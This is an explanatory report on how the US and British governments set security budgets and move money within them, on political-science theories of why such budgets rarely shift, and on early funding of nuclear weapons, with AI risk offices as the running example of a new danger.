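# Reallocating government security budgets to new technology risks: precedents and political barriers

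## How governments set security budgets and move money within them

A government's security budget pays for its armed forces and intelligence agencies and, on a broader definition, for the civil offices that guard against epidemics, computer attacks and dangerous technology. Most of the money goes to the same things as the year before. When a new danger appears, such as nuclear weapons in the 1940s, anthrax in the post in 2001 or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now, ministers and legislators have to decide how much to spend on it and where to find the money. Legislatures vote money for stated purposes and periods, so an official who wants to spend money voted last year for tanks on a new danger needs permission. Who can give it depends on where the money is and where it has to go.

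When politicians speak of "shifting" a budget, they may mean reallocation, new money or relabelling. Reallocation, in the strict sense, moves money to a new purpose so that another identifiable purpose gets less. For example, the Army buys two fewer helicopters and the money goes to an AI office. If Congress gives the AI office the same sum and the Treasury borrows it, that is new money, and the Army still buys the helicopters. If the Army starts calling the target-recognition software it already buys an "AI programme", it has only relabelled existing spending.

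To tell which of these happened in a particular case, one has to ask how much money moved, from which account, by what procedure, who lost funding, and whether the change lasted. Who lost funding is the most informative question, because if no one did, the announced sum is either new money or existing spending under a new label. Duration matters nearly as much, since governments often respond to a scare with a one-off sum that runs out before the danger has passed.

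### How the United States sets the total

The Pentagon plans its spending through Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. Robert McNamara introduced an early form of this process as defence secretary in the 1960s. In planning, the Secretary's office decides what the forces should be ready to do. In programming, each military service and defence agency proposes what to buy, and how many people to employ, over the next five years. In budgeting, the first of those years becomes a detailed request, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget checks and can alter. In execution, the Pentagon spends the money.

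These stages overlap. In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon was spending fiscal 2027 money (the US fiscal year starts on 1 October) and finishing its request for 2028. An official who first noticed a danger that autumn would ordinarily have been asking for money to spend from October 2028. In *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform and Other Budget Execution Flexibilities* (2025), the Pentagon argued that the pace of technological change requires a quicker and more flexible process.

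The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) sets out the legal deadlines: the President's budget request is due on the first Monday of February, and the Pentagon's five-year plan within five days of it. Congress votes defence money one year at a time, and the later years of the plan are not binding. They still matter, because supporters of a new programme must displace one already in the plan or persuade someone to raise the total. In 2025 the administration missed the deadline, releasing its request in pieces between 2 May and 26 June without the plan's figures for 2027 to 2030. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill on 12 June, two weeks before the expanded justification documents appeared, and the tables in its report compared each line with the previous year's amount but not with the President's request.

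Congress divides its budget work between two sets of committees. The armed services committees write an authorisation act, which creates or ends programmes and sets ceilings for them but normally provides no money. The appropriations committees write the acts that provide the money, and a programme that is authorised but receives no appropriation has none to spend. The two sets of committees can disagree about amounts. For a set of major weapons in fiscal 2027, the Congressional Research Service found that the House Armed Services Committee proposed authorising $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed providing $3.2 billion less than the request.

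Each appropriations committee divides its total among twelve subcommittees, which write one bill apiece. Within a subcommittee's share, more money for one programme means less for another, and a small group of members can make that trade themselves. Moving money between subcommittees requires the full committee to change the shares. Most of the Pentagon's money comes through the Defense subcommittee. The main civilian office for testing AI systems is in the Commerce Department and gets its money through the subcommittee for Commerce, Justice and Science. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Enacted Legislation* lists the two under separate laws, with the Commerce money enacted in January 2026 and the Pentagon's on 3 February.

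A further barrier separates defence from civilian spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* put the bill's total at $838.7 billion, of which $180 million, or about 0.02%, counted as non-defence. For most of the 2010s, and again in fiscal 2024 and 2025, Congress set separate legal caps for the two categories, so savings in one could not fund the other. Those caps have lapsed, but Congress still tends to bargain over two separate totals.

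Congress can raise one total and cut the other in the same year. *Republicans Unveil $1 Trillion+ Defense Funding Bill, Largest in History* (2026), a June press release in which House Democrats complained of this, contrasted a $234 billion rise for the Pentagon with "steep cuts to domestic programs". The release is partisan, but the size of the rise is not in dispute. It is hard to say whether such a year amounts to a reallocation, because no rule connects the cut in one bill to the increase in another, and each subcommittee can truthfully deny having paid for the other's programmes.

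### Reprogramming and transfer

Once Congress has voted the money, the Pentagon has two ways of redirecting it without a new law. Reprogramming keeps the money inside one appropriation account, such as the Army's account for buying aircraft, and changes what it pays for. The Pentagon's financial regulations, in the passage that the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes, call this a "realignment of budget authority", usually towards a need that nobody had funded. A transfer carries money from one account to another and requires authority in law. (Pentagon forms put both under the heading "reprogramming action", which causes some confusion.)

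The Defense Department can reprogram small amounts without permission from Congress. For fiscal 2026, the limit is $15 million, or, on a procurement or research line, $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement on the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The limit on a $30 million research line is therefore $6 million. These limits are cumulative, so an official cannot avoid them by splitting a large reprogramming into several small ones.

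A fiscal 2025 guide that the Department of Defense wrote for its own budget staff sets conditions besides size. A small shift may not start a new programme, end a procurement or development project, change what Congress intended, or affect an item in which Congress has declared a special interest. The ban on starting programmes matters most for a new danger, because it means the Pentagon can use the small-shift rule to add money only to AI work that already has a budget line.

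Anything larger needs approval in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that this approval comes from eight legislators, the chairman and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the appropriations and armed services committees in each house. A later edition notes that the committees may approve a request, deny it or adjust the amount. Answers take weeks at best and often months. Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reported that appropriators blame the Pentagon for part of the delay, saying their staff spend much of their time waiting for details that should have come with the request.

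According to the same article, the Army asked Congress to loosen the rules by raising the $15 million threshold to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research. Appropriators refused and told the department not to send similar requests again. They argued that moving money during the year without supervision creates uncertainty for the programmes that lose it and for their suppliers. But they agreed to all 13 budget line mergers the Army had proposed. These mergers may be important because moving money within a single large line does not count as reprogramming.

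The U.S. Congress sets an annual ceiling on transfers in section 8005 of the defence appropriations act. The House-passed text for fiscal 2026 allows $6 billion (about 0.7 percent of the money in the act), down from $8 billion in 2025. The Secretary of Defense must find that a transfer is necessary in the national interest, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget must approve it. The money may go only to higher-priority items, for "unforeseen military requirements", and not to any item that Congress has already refused.

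Timing rules limit this further. Except in a certified emergency, the Pentagon may not move any of the year's money until it has sent Congress a baseline showing every budget line. It sent the fiscal 2026 baseline, the *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), with letters dated 4 March 2026, five months into the fiscal year. Requests that combine several moves must reach Congress before 30 June, so the main period for moving fiscal 2026 money lasted a little under four months.

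Section 8005 requires only prompt notice and does not give the committees a veto. The Pentagon says in its guide that its practice of waiting for the committees' approval is based on an "understanding" with them.

### The border wall transfers

That understanding broke down in 2019. Congress had voted President Trump far less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, and in February he declared a national emergency. The Pentagon then used section 8005 to move $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account, which by law can pay for fences across smuggling routes. The first $1 billion came from Army personnel money. Two House committees refused approval, but the department went ahead. In September it took another $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects, under an emergency power in section 2808 of the US military code, and in February 2020 it moved another $3.8 billion from funds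 for aircraft, ships and National Guard equipment.

Close to $10 billion thus moved to a new purpose in a year, without an appropriation for it. Opponents sued, arguing that section 8005 barred using the money for a wall Congress had just declined to fund. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020, but the Supreme Court had already let construction continue during the case. The losers were easy to identify: bases and schools waiting for buildings, and programmes whose aircraft were cut. President Biden stopped the work in January 2021, and the Pentagon later returned some of the unspent money to the original projects.

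Congress responded most clearly on construction. Its defence policy act for fiscal 2021 capped projects under section 2808 at $500 million per emergency, and at $100 million inside the United States, limits that the Department of Defense still lists in its guide. Trump cited the cap as one of his reasons for vetoing the act, and Congress overrode him. Congress also cut the reprogramming threshold for procurement, which was $20 million before the dispute, and has only partly restored it. The ceiling on transfers, however, is higher now than in 2019. Legislators evidently still want the Pentagon to be able to move money, but they want to be asked first. The wall is a large part of why requests for more freedom now meet suspicion, though the appropriators who turned down the Army's request in 2026 gave other reasons.

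### Supplementals, reconciliation and rescission

If no existing programme can spare the money, the administration can ask Congress for more. A supplemental is an extra appropriation outside the regular cycle, and like any law it needs the approval of both houses and the President's signature. Congress usually labels it emergency spending, which exempts it from the ordinary limits, so no other programme has to shrink. How quickly it passes depends on how frightened legislators are. Congress passed $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2026 the White House asked for a supplemental to cover military operations against Iran. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that in August members were still discussing whether to put some of that money into a different bill.

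The other bill was a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to write spending or tax changes. Its advantage is that the Senate can pass the resulting bill by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The armed services committees write the defence part, without the appropriators. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion to commit over five years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of its provisions did not specify which type of account the money belonged in. Five-year funding with few conditions is close to ideal for an official starting a new programme.

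Reconciliation is also an unreliable source of money. The Pentagon wrote its fiscal 2026 request assuming that reconciliation would pay for certain items, but the law as passed did not match that assumption. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the department reported $26.6 billion in resulting shortfalls. The committee had room for only $8.4 billion above the request and left most of the gap unfilled. The administration still placed $350 billion of its 2027 request, including money for drones and AI, in another reconciliation bill. In June, Senate Republicans said Congress was unlikely to pass one that large, according to Defense One's *'A terrible risk'* (2026).

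Rescission cancels money that Congress has already appropriated. Under a 1974 law, the President may propose a rescission and withhold the funds for 45 days of congressional session. Unless both houses pass a bill in that time, the agency must release the funds. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $9 billion this way, most of it for foreign aid and the rest for public broadcasting. A rescission does not move the money elsewhere, so to reallocate it Congress has to pair the rescission with an appropriation for the new purpose. Congress can also use such a pairing to give a programme more time to spend its money. One clause of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) rescinds the unspent balance of a broadband programme and appropriates an equal sum for the same programme with a later expiry date, so that rescission should not be counted as a loss.

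### Stopgap laws and the ban on new programmes

The act with the broadband clause is a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding when Congress has not finished the new year's spending bills. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August 2026 and the House 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it runs until 11 December. Breaking Defense's *House passes funding stopgap averting government shutdown in October* (2026) reports that current weapons programmes can continue at fiscal 2026 levels.

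New projects can't begin under the committee's text. Section 102 forbids the Pentagon to produce anything that had no production money in 2026 or earlier, to raise production rates, or to start any project for which funds were unavailable in 2026. It defines "project" to include individual budget lines and smaller items within them. Section 104 applies the same rule to projects and activities in every other department, including Commerce. An office that Congress funded in 2026 therefore continues at its old size, whatever the President has since requested for it, while an office that Congress has never funded has to wait to start.

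Congress does write exceptions. One section lets the Navy spend up to about $2.6 billion, across twenty entries, on cost increases for ships that Congress first funded in earlier years, going back to 2013. Another allows up to $2.85 billion for "National Security Systems", the government's name for its most sensitive computers and networks. Each exception names an account that already exists. Someone also has to request it, and a programme that has not started has few people to do so.

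These limits matter because stopgaps are common and often long. The Pentagon ran on a stopgap for all of fiscal 2025 and could start only projects provided for in one of two unfinished bills. In fiscal 2026, a 42-day lapse in funding was followed by a stopgap with the usual ban on new projects, then a second lapse, and the full-year act arrived four months late. During the 42-day lapse, the department operated partly on $382.4 billion in uncommitted balances from earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those balances were tied to the purposes of earlier acts, so they could support existing programmes but not new ones. For fiscal 2027, negotiators had settled neither the amounts nor the conditions with three weeks of the stopgap left, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy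 group for researchers.

### Britain: one settlement, few votes

In Britain the argument over budgets takes place inside the government, mostly before Parliament hears of it. Every few years the Treasury holds a spending review and agrees annual spending limits with each department. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and investment budgets up to 2029-30. Departments then present annual Estimates to the House of Commons, which may reject or reduce them but not increase them. In practice the Commons does neither, and it last refused a government an Estimate in 1919, over the cost of a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

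In Britain, the Treasury controls how departments move money, as congressional committees do in Washington. Departments can move money fairly freely within their limits, but they need Treasury consent to use investment money for day-to-day spending or to spend ring-fenced money on anything other than its set purpose. Two ministers and the Treasury would have to agree to move £100 million from the Ministry of Defence to the science department, which houses Britain's AI Security Institute. The change would then appear in both departments' Supplementary Estimates towards the end of the financial year, and the Commons would approve it along with the rest of the Estimates.

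The British government therefore needs far fewer approvals than the American one to reallocate money. But if a danger becomes plain a year after a spending review, every department's money has already been allocated. Unless ministers reopen the settlement, a new programme must get money from the Treasury's small reserve or wait for the next review. Nobody outside the British government also has the power to add money that ministers did not request, whereas Congress routinely adds money the administration did not ask for.

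### Moving $100 million out of an army helicopter

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 the Secretary of Defense decides that $100 million would do more good in AI than in army aviation. The baseline that the Department of Defense filed in March lists $913.1 million for new Black Hawk helicopters, but a footnote bars moving that money to other purposes. It also lists $361.7 million for rebuilt Apaches, but Congress added $360 million of that, and the act forbids moving such additions elsewhere. That leaves $628.8 million for ten Chinooks, which are heavy transport helicopters. If the Secretary took $100 million from that, the Army would buy one or two fewer Chinooks.

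Suppose the money is to go first to a Pentagon AI office funded from the defence-wide research account. Aircraft procurement is a separate account, so this is a transfer under section 8005. The $100 million is more than six times the $15 million threshold and would use a sixtieth of the year's $6 billion allowance. The Secretary has to state that the need is unforeseen and of higher priority, and the budget director has to agree. The department then asks the four committees for their consent. It also has to explain why the Army can spare the money, usually by saying the funds are surplus. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* (2026), a real request from March 2026, described $200 million of defence-wide operating money as "in excess to need". If everyone consents, the $100 million takes on the conditions of its new account, including an earlier deadline for committing it, which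 moves from September 2028 to September 2027.

The committees can withhold their consent. When the Pentagon proposed buying only five Chinooks in 2027, for $0.33 billion, the House Armed Services Committee authorised twelve and the House Appropriations Committee raised the funding to $0.77 billion, according to Congressional Research Service tables.

Moving the same $100 million to the civilian testing centre, the Commerce Department office founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in 2025, would require a new law, because Section 8005 covers only moves among the Pentagon's own military funds. Congress would have to take the money from the Chinook line and appropriate it to Commerce. This ordinarily means lowering the Defense subcommittee's share and raising the share for Commerce, Justice and Science in both houses.

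| Who must consent | Chinook to a Pentagon AI office | Chinook to the civilian testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Executive officials | Defense Secretary, budget director | Defense Secretary, Commerce Secretary, budget director |
| Committees of Congress | Appropriations and armed services in each house (4) | Both appropriations committees, both Defense subcommittees, both Commerce subcommittees (6) |
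| Full chambers | None | House; Senate, in practice with 60 votes |
| President's signature | No | Yes |
| Consents in all | 6 | 12 |

The count for the civilian route falls to nine if Congress acts without a proposal from the administration. The gap looks wider when counting the people who must approve each move. Ten people can approve the move within the Pentagon, while the move to Commerce needs majorities in both chambers and cannot happen until Congress passes its next appropriations bill.

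Officials can work around this by using the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. The Pentagon could hire the testing centre to examine AI systems that the armed forces plan to use. It would first have to move the $100 million from the Chinook line to a suitable research account, which would require the same six consents as before. The centre would then be working for the Pentagon, with money that could be used only for the Pentagon's purposes and would expire on its schedule. The arrangement would not increase the centre's own budget in the Commerce bill the following year.

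## Why security budgets rarely shift: theories and evidence

Procedure only partly explains why so little money moves. A British government needs far fewer approvals to move money than an American one, yet most British budgets also change little from year to year. Political scientists have looked for causes that the two systems share, starting with how officials cope with a budget too large for anyone to examine in full.

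### Last year's budget as the base

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody in Washington could review every programme from scratch each year. Officials therefore treated most of last year's sum, which they called the "base", as settled and debated small increases or cuts. They also expected each agency to get its "fair share" of any general rise or fall. This account of budgeting is known as incrementalism.

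Two years later Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster turned the idea into equations. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it got last year, and Congress grants a fixed fraction of the request:

R(t) = b × A(t − 1) + error

A(t) = a × R(t) + error

Here R is the agency's request, A is the money Congress appropriates and t is the year. Suppose an agency habitually asks for 10 percent more than it last received (b = 1.10) and Congress cuts each request by 4 percent (a = 0.96). An agency with $100 million then asks for $110 million and gets $105.6 million. Each year's budget is 1.056 times the last, apart from the error term.

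Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky fitted these equations, and some variants, to the budgets of 56 civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. For most agencies, the equations accounted for well over 90% of the variation, although a and b occasionally had to change during the period. Many of those changes came in the early Eisenhower years, after the presidency had changed party for the first time in two decades.

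The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any budget that grows over time will correlate closely with its own value a year earlier, even if it jumps 20 percent one year and doesn't change the next. The agencies were all civilian, so the result doesn't bear directly on the Pentagon. An agency's total can also look incremental while funding for its individual programmes rises and falls sharply, as Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp showed in 1973 for the Atomic Energy Commission.

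Some figures in Wildavsky's own book also fit poorly with the theory that budgets change in small steps. Of 444 annual changes in the budgets of 37 domestic agencies, just over half were within 10 percent, but 31 (7 percent) were 50 percent or more.

### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a theory, punctuated equilibrium, that explains both long stability and sudden change. In their account, presidents, ministers and legislators can attend to only a few matters at a time, so they leave most policy to the specialists who run it, and those specialists generally like it as it is. Warnings from outside accumulate with little effect. When an issue finally gets leaders' attention, they respond to years of neglected warnings all at once, and often overreact.

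If this is right, annual budget changes should include many tiny ones, a few enormous ones and few in between. Researchers test for this pattern with a statistic called kurtosis. They measure each change's distance from the average change, average the fourth powers of these distances, and divide by the square of the average squared distance. Fourth powers magnify extreme values, so a few huge changes raise the kurtosis. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

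Imagine two countries with 100 budget lines each:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that do not change | 50 | 98 |
| Lines that rise | 25, by 2% each | 1, by 10% |
| Lines that fall | 25, by 2% each | 1, by 10% |
| Average squared change | 2 | 2 |
| Average fourth power | 8 | 200 |
| Kurtosis | 8 ÷ 2² = 2 | 200 ÷ 2² = 50 |

Country A and Country B have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. But an official in Country A can expect a small adjustment every other year, while one in Country B will probably see no change for decades and then a large, sudden one.

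In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) examined annual percentage changes in categories of spending in Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany and the United States, including some state and local budgets. In every country, under both parliamentary and presidential systems, they found more very small changes and more very large ones than a normal distribution would produce. Local budgets were less prone to jumps than national ones. Differences between countries roughly matched how hard each country's institutions make it to reach a decision, which Jones and colleagues call "friction".

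They went further and argued that the changes follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes large changes rarer by the same factor. With an exponent of 2, for example, changes above 40 percent are a quarter as common as changes above 20 percent. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, they would be about 1/700 as common.

That stronger claim is open to doubt. The usual evidence for a power law is a straight line when the data are plotted on logarithmic scales. Fatke (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, pointed out that a power law must produce such a line but that other distributions can look much the same. Many researchers use L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that a single extreme value distorts less. As Fatke notes, it can reveal fat tails but can't identify the distribution that produced them.

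The evidence for the fat tails themselves is stronger. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* reports that leaving out potentially misleading series hardly changed the shape of the distribution of US federal budget changes. *Explaining Punctuations* rules out the possibility that all the big US jumps came from one historical period.

The 2009 study's most useful finding for reallocation is that, in most of the countries, budget increases were more likely to be extreme than cuts were. This is partly arithmetic, since a programme's budget can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. It is also consistent with governments having paid for sudden priorities by borrowing, or by trimming many programmes slightly, instead of taking the whole sum from one programme. Percentage changes can't confirm this, because they don't record where the money came from.

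### What voters reward

Limited attention explains why leaders miss dangers, but they also often fail to act on dangers they know about. One possible reason is that voters don't reward them for acting.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on American floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage in over 3,000 counties. They counted spending in the three years before each election and separated relief, such as payments for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers. They then compared each county with itself across elections, after removing the effect of nationwide changes in each election year.

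Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect, too small to distinguish from zero. In line with this, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004 and $195 million a year on preparedness.

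Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, cut damage over the next four-year term by 0.105 percent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 in that term. Because projects such as flood barriers last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra put the total savings at about $15 for each dollar, after allowing for wear and for the return that the money could have earned elsewhere.

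People often quote the $15 figure without its margin of error. For the first term alone, the statistical uncertainty runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar spent. The $15 figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. But even the low end would justify the spending, so the case for more preparedness doesn't depend on the exact figure.

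Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than spending on preparedness. They couldn't properly test whether voters would reward preparedness spending that benefited individuals, because only 0.4 percent of it did.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending, even though respondents were told that the governor had raised taxes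 and cut other programmes to pay for it.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys like these, so Gilens and colleagues looked at votes on state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 percent of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

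The two studies can both be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted when most of them had probably never heard of the flood barrier, while Gilens and colleagues told people about it. Politicians may also misjudge the demand. Legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief after a disaster than about preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency tried to make preparedness visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million. The Democratic vote rose 1.9 points more in the counties involved than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, although Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could account for it.

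The finding on relief may not generalize either. *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, found no significant reward for mayors whose areas received disaster aid. After Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in 2005, the federal government paid out more than $94 billion in relief, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections.

None of the surveys covered the hardest part of reallocation, which is specifying whose funding to cut. Respondents who accepted cuts to "other government programs" weren't told which programmes, so nobody whose job was at stake had a reason to object. When a real defence budget threatens people's jobs, they find out quickly.

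### Jobs, service shares and committees

Weapons contracts, like disaster relief, give money directly to people who can see where it came from. In 2012 the Army wanted to pause work on its Abrams tanks because it had enough. The only plant that assembled them was in Lima, Ohio, and it had suppliers in many states. Congress voted nearly half a billion dollars over two years to keep the work going. The House committees followed the same pattern when they added to the Chinook order in the 2027 bills.

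Besides pointing to jobs, the plant's defenders argued that skilled workers leave when a factory closes and that reopening it later costs money. This makes it hard to tell how much local interests influenced any single vote. In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer found that members of Congress fight hard for local contracts, but that the contracts have little effect on their votes on major weapons, which ideology predicted better.

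Military base closures offer clearer evidence. After Congress tightened the rules in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which bases to close, and agreed to accept or reject its list as a whole. Five rounds of closures followed, the last in 2005. Members evidently could accept cuts as long as they didn't have to vote on each base separately and many districts lost at once. Since 2005 Congress has rejected the Pentagon's requests for another round.

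The Army, Navy and Air Force each guard their share of the Pentagon's budget. From the end of the Vietnam War to 2001, the Army got roughly a quarter, the Navy and Air Force got around three-tenths each, and the rest went to defence-wide agencies. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the Army's share, but much of the increase came from supplemental appropriations, and the share fell again when the wars wound down. Sharp (2026), in *Modest and balanced*, found that the build-up of 2017 to 2020 brought modest increases, spread evenly among the services, although people at the time described it as a colossal rebuilding that favoured the Air Force and Navy over the Army. Sharp concluded that the status quo in defence policy is "highly stable".

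Even when a military service gives up a programme, it tries to keep the money. The Army cancelled its Comanche scout helicopter in 2004 on the understanding that the $14.6 billion planned for it would stay in Army aviation. This did reallocate money, from the Comanche to hundreds of other helicopters. An Army chief who expected the savings to go to another service would have had little reason to propose the cancellation.

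Committees face the same incentive. Members of the Defense subcommittee who cut a helicopter can spend the savings on something else the armed forces want and take credit for it. If the savings go to a civilian testing office, they still face complaints from the helicopter plant, but another subcommittee gets the credit. There is less direct evidence for this barrier than for the others, because trades that nobody proposes leave no record. The link between friction and budget jumps in the 2009 study is consistent with this barrier, but the study compared whole political systems and couldn't isolate the effect of separate committees.

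### Crises as openings

Large changes do happen, and two political scientists have given influential accounts of when. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon wrote that the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood usually develop separately. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time. Someone with a proposal ready can then attach it to a current problem, but there is probably too little time to start drafting one.

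Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or potentially so, and which the public and the government learn about at the same time. Birkland found that their effect depends on who is organised to use them. After earthquakes, a community of engineers and scientists pressed Congress for safer buildings and more research. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

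The disaster data support part of this. On average, preparedness spending in a county didn't rise after it suffered damage, so an ordinary disaster doesn't seem to open a window. Katrina did open one in California, where experts had called the Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, seven months before the storm. Large-scale action came only in 2006, when voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Voters in Los Angeles supported the measure by two to one, although most of the money would go elsewhere in the state.

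Interest in flood protection soon faded in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the questions differed, which exaggerates the fall. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began a levee project due for completion in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Katrina struck.

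A crisis can also draw money away from other dangers. Federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the new priority given to terrorism after September 2001. Total spending including the firefighting grants rose to $3.55 per person, but most of those grants were connected with terrorism, the kind of disaster that had just happened.

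### The case for inertia

Wildavsky thought incremental budgeting was sensible as well as common. Nobody can predict the full effects of a large change, and small steps are easier to reverse. Using last year's budget as the base also avoids an annual argument about whether to have a navy. Stability matters in defence because ships take years to build and suppliers will not train welders for orders that may be cancelled. The appropriators who refused the Army's request for looser reprogramming rules in 2026 made much the same argument.

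Inertia also protects against false alarms. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Congress voted $135 million for vaccines within weeks of President Ford's request. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but no epidemic came. The government halted the programme that December, after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. The case is a good warning because officials had acted on a reasonable reading of the evidence.

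Shifting a budget quickly to follow a fashionable idea can waste more money than shifting it slowly. Around 2000, the US Army's leaders became convinced that light vehicles linked by computer networks would replace heavy armour. They cancelled or cut dozens of existing programmes to help pay for the change, which is the kind of reallocation that reformers ask for. The centrepiece, Future Combat Systems, cost about $18 billion before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. By then, roadside bombs in Iraq had shown the value of heavy armour.

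These examples justify some delay, but not equal delay for every danger. Waiting works well when time will expose a mistake cheaply, as it would have with the Army's vehicles, but badly when the first clear proof of a danger is the disaster itself. Inertia delays action in both cases. It slows the response to sound warnings as well as foolish ones, and it protects failing programmes as well as working ones.

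### Predictions for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster

The two main theories lead to different predictions about funding for a danger, such as advanced AI, that experts take seriously before it has done great harm. If incrementalism is right, a new office will grow steadily from whatever base it first gets. At the 5.6 percent a year in the example above, an office that starts with $10 million needs 42 years to reach $100 million. Punctuated equilibrium implies years of very little funding and then a jump, but the theory can't predict when.

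Either way, the early money is likely to be new or relabelled, because taking it from an existing programme creates opponents immediately, while few voters notice and approve. Most of it will probably go to organisations that already have a budget line and a supportive subcommittee. Equipment made in many districts is likely to attract more money than testing or prevention, which employ few people and have little visible to show when they succeed. Officials who find savings will probably spend them within the same service or department.

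Funding should grow quickly after a disaster, probably through a supplemental, and go to proposals already written. It should favour protection against a repeat of that event, perhaps at the expense of protection against related dangers. Within a few years it should start to shrink, unless by then it pays for jobs or supports a profession that will lobby for it. If a government took a large sum from a named programme before any disaster and kept up the new spending for a decade, that would be evidence against most of these predictions.

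## Paying for nuclear weapons and for defence against them, 1940 to 1961

The United States began paying for an atomic bomb in 1940, before anyone knew whether one would work. The physicists who asked for the money feared that Germany would build one first. Over the next two decades the government spent heavily on nuclear weapons and rearranged its armed forces around them. It also had to decide how much to spend protecting Americans from Soviet bombs.

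### How the Army paid for the bomb

The first recorded money for uranium research came from the armed services, though the President's emergency funds may have paid for some of the early work. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history released in August 1945, describes a transfer of $6,000 from the Army and Navy in February 1940 to buy materials. The National Defense Research Committee, a group of scientists, took over the work that June, though the Army and Navy at first still supplied the funds. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000, while its radar laboratory in Massachusetts had a budget of several million dollars. That autumn President Roosevelt agreed to finance a larger effort from "a special source", which Smyth does not identify.

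The Army paid for more than 99 percent of the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, the project received $0.5 million under the committee, $14.6 million under the wartime research office that absorbed it, and $2.2 billion under the Manhattan District, the unit of the Army Corps of Engineers that built the plants.

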